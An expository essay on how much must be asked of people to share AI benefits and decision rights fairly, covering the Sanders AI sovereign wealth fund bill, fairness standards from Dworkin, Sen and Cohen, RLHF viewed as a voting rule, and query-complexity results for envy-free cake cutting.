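# How much must be asked: eliciting private values to share AI benefits and decision rights

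## What is shared out and what it costs to ask

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want so that decisions affecting them can take it into account. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and companies could share out the benefits of AI, such as money, computing power and use of the systems, and because somebody has to decide how those systems behave. Dividing the benefits or the authority over AI systems fairly may depend on facts that only the recipients know. Collecting those facts takes time and money, and people have a reason to distort their answers if they expect them to affect the decision.

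### A payout that needs no questions

Some schemes share out AI benefits without asking people what they value. One is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large models or advanced robotics would pay a tax in newly issued stock, enough to give the government half of its equity. A state-owned investment fund, like the ones Norway and Alaska built on oil money, would hold the shares. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this money could initially provide a payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America.

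Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people, so payments of that size would use up the whole sum. Yet the bill also lists health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses for the money, and it leaves the split to Congress. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders would put later gains into such public goods if the companies grow. Until then, any money spent on housing would reduce the payments, and the bill contains no procedure for learning whether recipients would accept that exchange. There may also be less than $350 billion to divide. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said the money would come from shareholder dividends and conceded to reporters that many AI firms make no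 profit.

The shares carry votes as well as income. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast all of these votes. The president would appoint its seven members from lists submitted by congressional leaders. One seat goes to a representative of labour, and others go to people with experience in fund management, AI, privacy and public safety. The commissioners must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the bill doesn't specify how to weigh these goals against each other. If a new model would make workplaces safer but eliminate 50,000 jobs, the commissioners would decide how many jobs the added safety is worth, then publish how they voted. Voters can influence these decisions by electing the president and members of Congress, but each vote combines their views on hundreds of issues, so officials can learn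 very little from it about how people value cash, housing or AI models.

The bill has been in committee since its introduction, and neither chamber has passed it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call thought it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it virtually no chance. When Sanders later told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* mentioned the ownership plan only as something he had introduced. The bill will lapse if it is still in committee when this Congress ends in January 2027. Public ownership could still happen without it, since the federal government has already taken stakes in 41 companies during the second Trump administration, according to the Cato Institute,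 a think tank. A Cato analyst told CBS News, for *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, that this happened without congressional approval.

Politicians and executives who like the general idea disagree about its form. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours investment accounts for children and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a wealth fund, according to a Semafor report relayed by TAG24. Vice President JD Vance seems to prefer "pre-distribution" (roughly, giving people assets early) to giving away cash, judging by his remarks in Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written about a universal basic income and universal capital accounts. Each of these proposals is partly a guess about what the recipients would choose.

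### Benefits and decision rights

Here, a benefit is anything of value from AI that can be shared out. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis summarise a report from the research organisation GovAI that sorts benefits into three forms. They write about sharing between countries, but the forms apply equally well to sharing among people.

- **Resources** for developing AI: computing power, training for engineers, datasets, know-how. Several states could run a common pool of computers, as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN.
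- **Access** to finished systems. A company could charge less in poorer countries, or a government could finance exports of its own firms' models.
- **Financial proceeds**. A company could promise to give away profits above some threshold, or a global fund could buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends.

Clare and colleagues find a different difficulty with each. Sharing computing power lets a country build its own AI, but it also spreads technology with military uses. Access is easier to arrange but needs safeguards against misuse. Money gives the recipient the most freedom, but it is hard to get from those who have it and may not help a country that wants to take part in developing the technology.

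A decision right is the authority to settle, alone or by a vote, a question about an AI system, such as whether a company may release a model or which requests a chatbot should refuse. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, list decision-making power separately from benefits among the things a global mechanism might distribute. The distinction matters for elicitation because two people can receive different benefits that suit them, but a model is either released or held back for everyone, so a decision right involves reconciling people who want different things.

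The Sanders bill attaches the benefit and the decision right to the same shares. Norway's fund, as TAG24 notes, holds at most 10% of any public company, which keeps it an investor, whereas half of OpenAI's equity would make the public closer to a co-owner. If people live partly on AI dividends, they lose income whenever their commissioners block a profitable product. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* similarly objected that Americans would own a profitable but toxic asset. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a fund may end up protecting the companies from regulation and competition. How people would vote may therefore depend on what they are paid, so asking about only one of the two could mislead.

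When the things people want are for sale, there is a good case for sending everyone the same amount of money and asking nothing. People can buy what they value, such as an AI tutor or a new boiler, and no official has to learn their preferences. Alaska has run a dividend like this for decades, and it paid $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. But a health ministry blocked by export controls cannot buy advanced chips, and nobody can spend a dividend on a vote over the release of a model. Where people want things like these, somebody has to find out whether they would rather have cash, access or a vote, and how much of one they would give up for another.

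### Values that only their owners know

A stakeholder is a person, group or state with a claim on a benefit or a decision right. A private value is how much an outcome is worth to a stakeholder when only that stakeholder knows it. For example, a government that wants technological independence might prefer a modest computing cluster to a sum of money worth much more, while a government that wants growth might take the money. An outsider cannot easily tell which of the two a government wants. A query is one question put to one stakeholder, such as "do you prefer X to Y?"

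Stakeholders' answers can give either ordinal information (which option they prefer) or cardinal information (how much they prefer it). The welfare of an outcome *x* is the sum of its values to all *n* stakeholders, *v<sub>1</sub>(x) + v<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + v<sub>n</sub>(x)*, where *v<sub>i</sub>(x)* is its value to stakeholder *i*.

Suppose three neighbours must choose together between a cash payment each and a year's access each to an advanced AI system. All three value the cash at $1,000. Two value the access at $900, while the third, who runs a small clinic and would use the system all day, values it at $2,500. Total welfare is $3,000 with cash and $4,300 with access. Rankings alone can't reveal this difference, because two people would rank cash first and one would rank access first even if the clinic owner preferred access by only a dollar.

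Adding up dollar values has a well-known weakness: a rich person can put a high figure on something he hardly wants. One can rescale everybody's values before summing, for instance so that each person's total is 1, but the choice of scale is a judgement about fairness that a questionnaire can't settle.

### The components of the cost

Elicitation cost is everything it takes to learn private values. The most obvious component is the number of queries, which can grow very quickly. Suppose the benefits come as 20 separate items and the value of one depends on which others come with it, as computing power is worth more to somebody who also gets training. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible bundles. At a minute per bundle, one respondent would need almost nine working years of 2,000 hours to value them all. No practical scheme covers every bundle, so designers have to choose which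 questions to leave out.

Bits measure the information in the answers, and one bit is a single yes or no. A complete ranking of ten options takes about 22 bits, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders and 22 yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish them. A score from 0 to 100 for each of the ten takes about 67. Counting bits is useful because it sets a minimum that no questionnaire can get below. The communication complexity of a problem is the fewest bits that the parties must exchange, in the worst case, to reach a correct outcome. Bits are a poor measure of effort, though. Sending 67 bits is practically free, but a person might need an evening to think through the one-bit answer to "Would you give up $400 a year for a vote on how AI models behave?"

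Asking also takes respondents' time. One minute from each of 8 billion people is 133 million hours, or about 67,000 working years of 2,000 hours. A minute from each of 340 million Americans, at an assumed $20 an hour, is worth about $113 million, which is 0.03% of the $350 billion that the Sanders fund might pay out in a year. A half-hour questionnaire would cost about 1% of that payout. So for a fund of that size and a short list of questions, the respondents' time is not by itself a reason to ask nothing.

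The rest of the work costs money: translating the questions, reaching people without a phone, and checking that nobody answers twice. A sample is far cheaper than a census, and the answers of a few thousand well-chosen respondents can show fairly closely how a whole country would split a budget between payments and housing. But giving different people different things requires finding out what each person would like, and a sample doesn't reveal that for anyone outside it.

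An AI system could do the questioning, and the main limit would probably be people's attention rather than computing capacity. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that people worldwide used about 125 tokens each per day in mid-2024, or about a paragraph (a token is a fragment of a word). It also estimates that the electricity American AI could draw in 2028 would support about 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, roughly a novel. The second estimate is generous because it uses the top of the range of forecasts and assumes that no power goes to training new models, but even a tenth of that amount is more than most people would care to read in a day.

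Long questionnaires also exhaust respondents' attention. After forty questions, people tend to hurry, tick the same column all the way down, or agree with any suggestion on the form. A longer questionnaire can therefore leave the designer knowing less than a shorter one would have. Respondents also lose privacy. A man who says he would trade his whole payment for a medical AI system has probably disclosed that somebody in his family is ill, and a seller who learns what he would pay can charge him that much.

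### Accuracy, cost and lies

A scheme that elicits values should get the outcome right, ask little of participants and resist manipulation. The example of the three neighbours shows how these aims can conflict. Suppose an official asks each of them for dollar values and picks the option with the higher total. If all answer honestly, access wins by $4,300 to $3,000. But if one of the two who slightly prefer cash claims that it is worth $3,000 to her, the reported total for cash rises to $5,000 and cash wins. Measured by their true values, she gains $100 and the three together lose $1,300.

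A simple majority vote removes that opportunity. With two options, she can do no better than vote for the one she prefers, so the vote is strategyproof, meaning that no stakeholder can gain by misreporting. It also requires about as little information as possible, one bit per person. But it selects cash, the option with lower welfare, even when everybody is honest. Honest, more detailed reports would have identified the better option, but asking for that detail also gave her a way to gain by lying.

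Economists and mathematicians built most of the theory of this conflict for auctions, voting and fair division, which is the study of how to split things such as a cake or an estate among people who value the pieces differently. Work that applies the theory to AI is recent, and the fit is imperfect in places. When a painting is auctioned, the auctioneer knows what is for sale before bidding starts, and bidders can inspect it. Wiaterek and Snoeij call the definition of AI "benefits" nebulous and contested, and the most valuable uses of AI may not exist yet. Many stakeholders could therefore be asked to value something they have never seen, before they have a settled value to report or hide.

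## What each standard of fairness needs to know

How much a scheme's designer has to ask people depends mostly on what the designer means by fair. If equal shares are fair, a list of names is enough. If the fair outcome is the one with the highest welfare, the designer needs everybody's private values on a single scale.

Amartya Sen (2011), in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*, observed that every procedure for collective choice uses some kinds of information and ignores others. Majority decision counts votes but doesn't directly consider how prosperous the voters are or how strongly they feel. In *Information and invariance in normative choice* (2011), Sen proposed assessing a principle by the information it requires and the information it rules out. In a scheme for sharing AI benefits, the information the principle requires determines how much people must be asked. The scheme can't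 respond to differences between people that the principle rules out, however much those differences matter to them.

### Two people and two goods

Suppose A and B must divide a stock of computing time and a stock of tutoring. A values all the computing at 80 and all the tutoring at 20, while B values them at 40 and 60. Both goods are divisible, half of a good is worth half as much as the whole, and a share is worth the sum of its parts. Walsh's survey *Fair Division* (2020) calls such values additive and gives examples that they don't fit. A second bicycle is worth less than the first, and a cricket bat is worth little without a ball. Computing and tutoring may well be worth more together too, but additive values keep the arithmetic simple.

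Equal shares require no queries. Each person gets half of each good and values that at 50. But if A took all the computing and B all the tutoring, A would value their share at 80 and B at 60. Equal shares are therefore not Pareto efficient here, because a division is Pareto efficient only when no other division would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Officials need to ask what people value only because people differ. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) described a case in which people are alike and equal shares do well. If everyone gets the same, diminishing benefit from eating a cake, equal slices produce both the highest total benefit and equal benefits. He called this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because nothing guarantees that people are alike.

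Consent takes one query per person, asking whether they would accept a division instead of an equal split. Both would accept the division worth 80 to A and 60 to B. They would also have no reason to refuse one that gives A all the computing and a sixth of the tutoring (83.3 and 50), or one that gives A only five eighths of the computing (50 and 75). Consent therefore rules out divisions that leave someone worse off than an equal split, but it doesn't choose among the rest. The answers also depend on what happens if someone refuses. If B would otherwise get nothing, he might accept a tenth of the tutoring, and his acceptance would be poor evidence that the division was fair.

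A division is envy-free if *v<sub>i</sub>(S<sub>i</sub>) ≥ v<sub>i</sub>(S<sub>j</sub>)* for every pair of people *i* and *j*, where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the share *i* receives. To check this, an official asks each person whether she would rather have somebody else's share, so ordinal answers are enough. A division is proportional if *v<sub>i</sub>(S<sub>i</sub>) ≥ v<sub>i</sub>(W)/n* for every person *i*, where *W* is everything there is to divide. Each person answers only one query to check this, but it is harder because she has to judge what fraction of the whole her share is worth.

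For A and B, these two standards coincide. Each values the two shares at 100 in total, so she doesn't envy the other exactly when she values her own share at 50 or more. With three people and additive values, envy-freeness is stricter. Someone who values her own share at 40% of the whole and the others at 45% and 15% has more than a third, but she still envies the person with the 45% share.

An official could reach the 80–60 division by asking each person which good she would rather have whole. A names computing and B names tutoring. Each gets her favourite of the two goods, which is worth at least half of the total to her, so neither envies the other, and the official never learns the four numbers. This works because A and B happen to prefer different goods. With many people, finding an envy-free division can take vastly more queries than checking one.

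If two hospitals both want a single server, no envy-free division exists. EF1 requires only that, for every *i* and *j*, there is some item *g* in *j*'s share such that *v<sub>i</sub>(S<sub>i</sub>) ≥ v<sub>i</sub>(S<sub>j</sub> without g)*. Each person then has to judge the others' shares with one item missing. This test is weak when there are few items. Giving the server to either hospital satisfies EF1, because that hospital's share is empty without it.

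### Dworkin's auction

Asking each person to name a favourite good isn't enough when both name the same one. Suppose B values the computing at 70 and the tutoring at 30. Now both want computing, so the official needs to know how much of it each would give up for tutoring, and can use an auction to find out.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used an auction to explain what equal shares could mean among people who want different things. Dworkin (1981), in *What is Equality?*, distinguished equality of welfare from equality of resources. Equality of welfare means transferring resources until no further transfer would make people's welfare more equal. Equality of resources, which he favoured, applies the same test to their shares. A wealthy man with one blind child and another who is a playboy with expensive tastes might divide his wealth differently under each standard. In Dworkin's auction, as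 Brown (2010) recounts it in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, shipwreck survivors each receive the same number of clamshells and bid with them for the island's resources. The division is equal only if it passes the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another survivor's bundle to his own. An auction passes because anybody who wanted a different bundle would have bid for it, according to lecture notes from Pomona College.

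A and B each get 100 shells to spend. If the computing and the tutoring each cost 100 shells, both people try to buy the computing. The market clears when all the computing costs 140 and all the tutoring costs 60. A spends all her shells on five sevenths of the computing. B gets equal value per shell from either good, and buys the tutoring and the remaining two sevenths of the computing. A values her share at 57.1 and B values his at 50, and neither prefers the other's. The auctioneer asked only what each would buy at given prices, though he may have had to ask about many prices. The final prices reveal that B values the computing and the tutoring in a ratio of seven to three.

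The bidding covers only what is for sale. Arneson (1989) describes Smith and Jones, who have similar tastes and abilities, except that Smith needs expensive crutches. If they have equal resources, Smith spends most of his on crutches, so calling the two equal seems forced. Dworkin's full envy test includes a person's talents and effort as well as his goods, but talents are awkward to auction. Brown discusses Dworkin's example of Adrian, a gifted farmer. The other survivors would bid so much for Adrian's labour that he would have to spend a large share of his shells to own his own time, and he could then hardly afford to spend that time writing mediocre poetry.

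Dworkin therefore proposed asking what insurance people would buy against disability and lack of talent if they all faced the same risks, and basing taxes and welfare payments on the answer. The payout would be the gap between the insured income and what a claimant could earn, which officials can't observe directly. The insurer would presume that he could earn the insured amount until he proved otherwise, then repeat the process with slightly lower amounts. Brown objects that this leaves the less talented with little choice of work. Jane, who could earn at the eightieth percentile, can take an easier job and still live decently, but John, who could only just earn the insured amount, gets no payout if he does the same. Equality of resources therefore requires a lot of information about what people are able to do, though not about how happy they are.

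### Bargaining from a fallback

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the outcome *x* that maximises the product of everybody's gains:

*(v<sub>1</sub>(x) − d<sub>1</sub>) × (v<sub>2</sub>(x) − d<sub>2</sub>) × … × (v<sub>n</sub>(x) − d<sub>n</sub>)*

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the value to person *i* of the fallback, the outcome if talks fail. The formula requires cardinal values, which an official can elicit with lotteries. The official asks A whether she would rather have the tutoring for certain or a chance of getting the computing and otherwise nothing. She is indifferent when the chance is one in four, so the computing is worth four times as much to her as the tutoring. Multiplying all of B's values by ten wouldn't change his answers to such questions. It would multiply every product by ten, but the same division would still be best, so nobody has to decide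 whether a unit of value to B equals a unit to A.

With the original values, and if both sides get nothing without an agreement, the formula gives A the computing and B the tutoring (80 × 60 = 4,800, against 2,500 for equal shares). If the fallback is an equal split, A has more to gain than B, and the formula moves a sixteenth of the computing to B, leaving A with a value of 75 and B with 62.5. If A already has an outside offer worth 70 and B has none, A gets all the computing and a quarter of the tutoring. A's share is then worth 85 to her and B's is worth 45 to him, and B envies her. A designer who chooses Nash bargaining therefore has to find out what each side could get elsewhere and accept that those with better alternatives will receive more.

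### Putting A and B on one scale

Other standards need a common scale. One is to choose the division that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Sen describes a refinement called leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on. In the example, this standard selects the division in which A keeps five sixths of the computing and B gets the rest and the tutoring, giving each a score of 66.7. This is the best result for the worst off only if 66.7 means the same for both. The utilitarian standard, which maximises the sum, selects 80 for A and 60 for B, on the assumption that a unit gained by A makes up for a unit lost by B.

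Suppose B's stakes are really ten times larger, so that he values the computing at 400 and the tutoring at 600.

| Standard | Question to each person | Division with the original values | Division if B's stakes are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | None | Half of each good (50 and 50) | No change |
| Consent | Would you accept this instead of an equal split? | Any that both value at 50 or more | No change |
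| Envy-freeness | Do you prefer the other share? | The same set | No change |
| Proportionality | Is your share worth at least half of the whole? | The same set | No change |
| Nash bargaining, fallback of nothing | At what odds would you risk one good for the other? | Computing to A, tutoring to B (80 and 60) | No change |
| Utilitarian sum | How much would each good add to your welfare, on a scale common to all? | Computing to A, tutoring to B (80 and 60) | Everything to B (0 and 1,000) |
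| Help for the worst off | How well off would you be, on that scale? | Five sixths of the computing to A, the rest to B (66.7 each) | All the computing and 84% of the tutoring to A (96.8 each) |

The same new fact can change what the last two standards recommend in opposite directions. Sen used a starker example against utilitarianism, in which a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. If utility grows with the square root of income, total utility is highest when the pleasure-wizard has 80% of the money, so the disabled person has less income and also gets less utility from it. Equalising their utility would instead give the disabled person 80%. Sen noted that disadvantage needn't work this way. A badly off person may gain more than others from the next dollar, and then maximising total utility would also mean giving that dollar to him.

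Helping the worst off also requires knowing what people already have. The last row of the table assumes that A and B start equally well off. If A began 500 units ahead, she would still get the computing, but about 97% of the tutoring would go to B. The utilitarian division would not change, because it depends only on gains. However, Sen points out that one could in principle observe how well off a person is, whereas her gain from one more unit is hypothetical, because it depends on what would happen if she had it.

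Asking B to choose between goods, bundles and lotteries, however many times, can't reveal that his stakes are ten times larger, because he would make the same choices with values of 400 and 600 as with 40 and 60. Dollar bids would partly reflect his wealth. An official could instead judge his stakes from his health, his work or what he lacks, or she could rescale everybody's values. Sen accepts that one can choose a scale on which equal numbers express equal moral importance, but thinks this route to utilitarianism is uncontroversial mainly "because it says so little". The official builds her view of how much each person matters into the scale, so the sum reflects that view.

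I find it hard to reject rough comparisons between people in extreme cases, since few doubt that dialysis matters more to a patient than a faster chatbot does to a hobbyist.

 Comparisons between people with ordinary and similar needs are much shakier, and most recipients of an AI dividend would be such people.

### Expensive and adapted tastes

Even a perfect common scale would leave the official with a problem about where people's values come from. In the last row of the table, A needs ten times as much as B to reach the same level, so A gets almost everything. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes John Rawls's example of one man who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Equal welfare would require giving the second man a higher income.

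Cohen responds by asking why a person needs more. He compares somebody who shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market, with somebody who needs kidney dialysis. Both may need twice the usual resources to be as well off as others, but Cohen would make other people pay only for the dialysis. His standard, equal access to advantage, compensates people for bad luck but not for their choices. Applying it takes more information than applying equal welfare, because the official must learn both what each person needs and how he came to need it. Cohen admits that the answer is often unclear, as with grumpy people, who might not be to blame for their grumpiness.

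Cohen also jokes about an official from the "Ministry of Equality" who calls to ask whether anyone is unusually happy today. He thinks this intrusion is a practical reason to prefer equal resources, which may take less prying, but he doesn't think it shows that equal welfare is the wrong ideal. The practical reason may be enough for someone designing a real scheme to choose equal resources.

People can also want too little. Prospect's review of Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* relays Sen's point that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do, so it takes more resources to satisfy them equally. A scheme that equalised satisfaction would therefore give men more resources because they expect more. Low expectations can also distort consent and the envy test, because a woman who has learned to expect little may accept a small share and envy nobody. Equal shares avoid the problem by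 ignoring tastes. Rawls avoided much of it by measuring advantage in primary goods, such as income and liberties, instead of utility. Officials can observe a person's income without asking how she feels about it, but they would then overlook Smith's need for crutches.

### One outcome for everybody

Several of these standards are hard to apply when stakeholders are settling a decision right, because there are no separate shares to envy. Equal treatment can still mean one vote each, and consent can still mean a veto, but a group that can't all agree needs a way to weigh one person's preference against another's.

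Rankings alone are a poor basis for collective choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how people rank those two, and making nobody a dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way out is to use richer information than rankings, which can't be compared between people. That again requires a common scale, with all its difficulties.

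Developers already make such choices when they train chatbots on human feedback. Annotators pick the better of two responses, and a model learns from their picks to score responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, this method ranks responses by the Borda rule, a voting method in which a response does well if a randomly chosen annotator is likely to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Because nobody records how much the annotators care, the method would pick cash for the three neighbours choosing between cash and AI access, as a majority vote would. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice in each comparison before training, which discards the size of the majority as well.

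A proposal from an online discussion among AI safety researchers would use far more information. An advanced AI would learn everybody's utility function, which gives a number to each possible future, and would then find a bargain among them. The fallback would be everyone's death, which the proposer took to be the likely result of failing to build an AI with acceptable goals. Because the bargain would cover everything people care about, including what happens to others, Nash bargaining could leave a hated man only a little better off than dead if millions of people want him to suffer.

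The proposer therefore removed preferences about other people's lives from a first round of bargaining. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be everything that person *i* experiences, *x<sub>−i</sub>* everything that the others experience, and *y* whatever nobody observes. The AI would replace *i*'s utility function *u<sub>i</sub>* with

*D<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>−i</sub>, y) = max<sub>x′</sub> u<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x′, y)*

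The first round would score each future for *i* as though everyone else's life had gone as *i* would like. If A wanted B to go without tutoring, her score would no longer depend on whether he got it. A second round would restore the original functions and use the first round's outcome as the fallback. A could still get her wish, but only if B received enough in return to be no worse off. The first round would remove kindness along with spite, since a mother's score would assume that her children were thriving whatever had happened to them. Her concern for them would count only in the second round.

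To carry this out, the AI would have to learn how each person values every combination of her own experiences, other people's experiences and the unobserved rest of the world. It would need to know what each preference is about, because the first round keeps a person's wishes about her own life but not those about a neighbour's. It would also need to know which futures each person considers worse than death, and people would have a reason to exaggerate that list to strengthen their position. If someone sincerely preferred extinction to any future containing suffering, there might be no bargain that everyone could accept. The proposer thought the two-round version would reduce the need to exclude such people, but another participant in the discussion saw no principled rule for deciding whom to leave out.

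## Theorems on dividing goods

Once a designer has chosen a standard of fairness, they need to know how many queries it takes to meet it. For the division of goods, mathematicians can often prove upper and lower bounds on this number. They prove an upper bound by describing one procedure and showing that it never needs more than a certain number of queries. A lower bound is harder to prove because it has to hold for every possible procedure.

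### Proving that fewer queries won't do

Suppose A and B must divide 1,024 indivisible goods so that the result is EF1, and an official may only ask questions that have one of them say which of two bundles they prefer. An opponent answers for both A and B. He has decided that they both value the same two goods at 1 each and everything else at 0, but he chooses which two only as he answers the questions.

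The official's first query compares bundle X with bundle Y. Each good is in X only, in Y only, or in both or neither, so at least one of these three groups contains 342 or more goods. The opponent places the two valuable goods somewhere in the largest group and answers to match. If the largest group is the goods in both or neither, X and Y are worth the same and either answer is consistent. The opponent does the same for each later query, so at least 114 goods might still be valuable after the second query, then 38, 13 and 5. If the official announces a division after the fifth query, one person must receive at least two of those five goods, and the opponent declares them to be the valuable ones. The other person has nothing of value and would still feel envy if one of the two were removed. No procedure can therefore guarantee EF1 with five queries. Computer scientists call this an adversary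 argument. Each answer leaves at least a third of the potentially valuable goods, so the lower bound on queries grows with the logarithm of the number of goods, and a thousand times as many goods would add only about six queries.

The floor applies to guarantees. Any procedure that stops after five queries fails on some values, but real people may never have those values. If A and B thought all the goods equally valuable, giving each 512 would be EF1 without any queries, though the official would have no way of knowing it. Ceilings can also mislead, because a procedure may use far fewer queries than its worst case. Most of these results also leave out constant factors, so "of order *n*<sup>2</sup>" could mean half of *n*<sup>2</sup> or a thousand times *n*<sup>2</sup>.

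### Dividing a year of computing time

Suppose A and B share a computing cluster for a year and can hand it over at any moment. A is preparing a spring launch, so she values each of the first three months at 20 and the other nine at 40 in total. B values every month equally. In cut-and-choose, the official asks A to cut the year into two parts that she values equally, and she cuts it in the middle of March. B takes the later part, which is worth 79 out of 100 to him, and A keeps the earlier part, which is worth 50 to her. Neither envies the other, and the official has learned only where A cut the year and which part B chose.

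It is better to choose than to cut. If B had cut the year at the end of June, A would have taken the first half, worth 73 to her, and left him with 50. (A could also have secured nearly 73 as the cutter by misreporting, if she had known B's values, and removing that temptation can take further queries.)

With more people, the official needs more than one cut. In the standard model, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb, the official can ask a person what an interval is worth to her (an evaluation query) or ask her to mark the point at which an interval with a given start reaches a given value (a cut query). Only queries are counted, not calculations. The model assumes infinitely precise answers, which no real person could give, but *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Nisan, 2017) shows that this matters little. Any procedure with *r* queries can be converted into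 one with *r* rounds of messages, each of order log(1/*ε*) bits, that meets the same standard to within *ε* of the whole. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the length of each message. The proof assumes that nobody places too much value on a tiny stretch of time.

Brânzei and Nisan also describe a way to be almost fair without asking any questions. The official cuts the year into many short slots and assigns each at random, which makes every share worth about 1/*n* to everybody. An error of 1% requires on the order of 10,000 cuts. Like the equal split, this would give B a share worth about 50 instead of 79, and he would have to stop and start his work thousands of times.

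Proportional division needs few queries per person. Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found the standard procedure in 1984. Suppose eight teams want time on the cluster. Each marks the point that divides the year in half by its own valuation, and the official cuts at the fourth mark from the left. The four teams that marked earliest go to the left part and the other four go to the right, so every team values its group's part at half or more. The official repeats this with each group of four and then with each pair. After three rounds, every team has at least an eighth of the year by its own valuation. The teams make 24 marks in all and answer some evaluation queries in the later rounds. With 1,024 teams, each team would make ten marks. The total number of queries is of order *n* log *n*, and Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs proved that no deterministic procedure can improve on that order. Arndt, Pruhs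 and Tran (2026), in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake*, proved that randomizing the procedure doesn't lower the order either, even on average, when each share must be a single interval.

Envy-freeness takes more queries because each team cares how the others divide their part. A team that goes left in the first round has no say in how the right is divided, and may prefer a block that someone there receives to its own. Ariel Procaccia proved in 2009 that the number of queries must be at least of order *n*<sup>2</sup>, and Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, extended this bound to procedures that make random choices. Their argument starts with teams that value all parts of the year equally, so an envy-free division has to give each team exactly 1/*n* of it. Suppose that one team instead puts slightly more value on one brief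 moment and slightly less on the time around it, within a stretch just over 1/*n* of a year long. That team will envy any other team that gets the moment. The official doesn't know which team or stretch is involved, and can detect the difference only by asking that team a query that starts or ends within that stretch. Any one query has a chance of roughly 2/*n*<sup>2</sup> of doing so.

Farhadi and Hajiaghayi show that a procedure that always succeeds needs at least *n*(*n* − 1)/2 queries on average. With 1,024 teams, that is 523,776 queries, or about 512 per team, compared with ten marks per team for proportionality. The bound holds even when everybody's values are uniform, because the official needs all these queries to make sure that nobody has an unusual preference.

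### The ceiling for envy-free division

With three people, a procedure by John Selfridge and John Conway divides the year without envy in a few steps. A cuts it into three parts that she values equally. B trims his favourite until it ties with his second favourite and puts the trimmings aside. C picks a part first, then B, and A takes the last one. B must take the trimmed part if C has left it. So far nobody envies anybody. Whichever of B and C has an untrimmed part then cuts the trimmings into three pieces of equal value to the cutter. The holder of the trimmed part picks first, A second and the cutter last. A wouldn't envy the holder of the trimmed part even if that person got all the trimmings, because that would only restore a part she valued the same as her own.

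The later procedures build on A's position relative to the holder of the trimmed part. One person dominates another when her advantage over him is at least as large as her value for everything still unallocated, so she would not envy him even if he received all of it. With more people, each attempt to divide the leftovers produces new leftovers, and the official has to keep establishing dominance between people until some can take their shares and leave.

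Steven Brams and Alan Taylor showed in 1995 that any number of people can share a divisible good in finitely many steps so that no one prefers another's share, but the number of steps in their procedure has no limit that depends only on the number of people. Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a procedure with such a limit in 2016. For *n* people, the limit is *n* raised to the power *n*, raised to the power *n*, and so on, in a tower of six *n*'s. Even a tower of five twos has 19,729 digits, so the limit is enormous even for two people, who can use cut-and-choose instead. Konstantin Sokolov modified the procedure and lowered the limit in 2023.

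This ceiling then fell repeatedly within three months. Ye and Bai (2026), in *Cutting Down the Tower*, lowered it to 2<sup>*n*</sup> times a power of *n*. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, gave a procedure that needs slightly more queries but takes only a few pages to describe and prove correct. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, proved the first polynomial ceiling, meaning a fixed power of *n*, that holds for every set of values. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi lowered the power in November. The last two procedures flip coins. They never return an unfair division, but the number of queries varies, so the ceiling applies to the average over the coin flips. Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, then gave a polynomial procedure that needs no coin flips.

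| Date | Procedure | Ceiling on queries, leaving out constant factors | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Aziz and Mackenzie | Tower of six *n*'s | Every run |
| 2023 | Sokolov | About *n* to the power 8*n*<sup>2</sup> | Every run |
| September 2026 | Ye and Bai | 2<sup>*n*</sup> times a power of *n* | Every run |
| October 2026 | Mackenzie and Suzuki | *n*<sup>30</sup>, times logarithms | Average |
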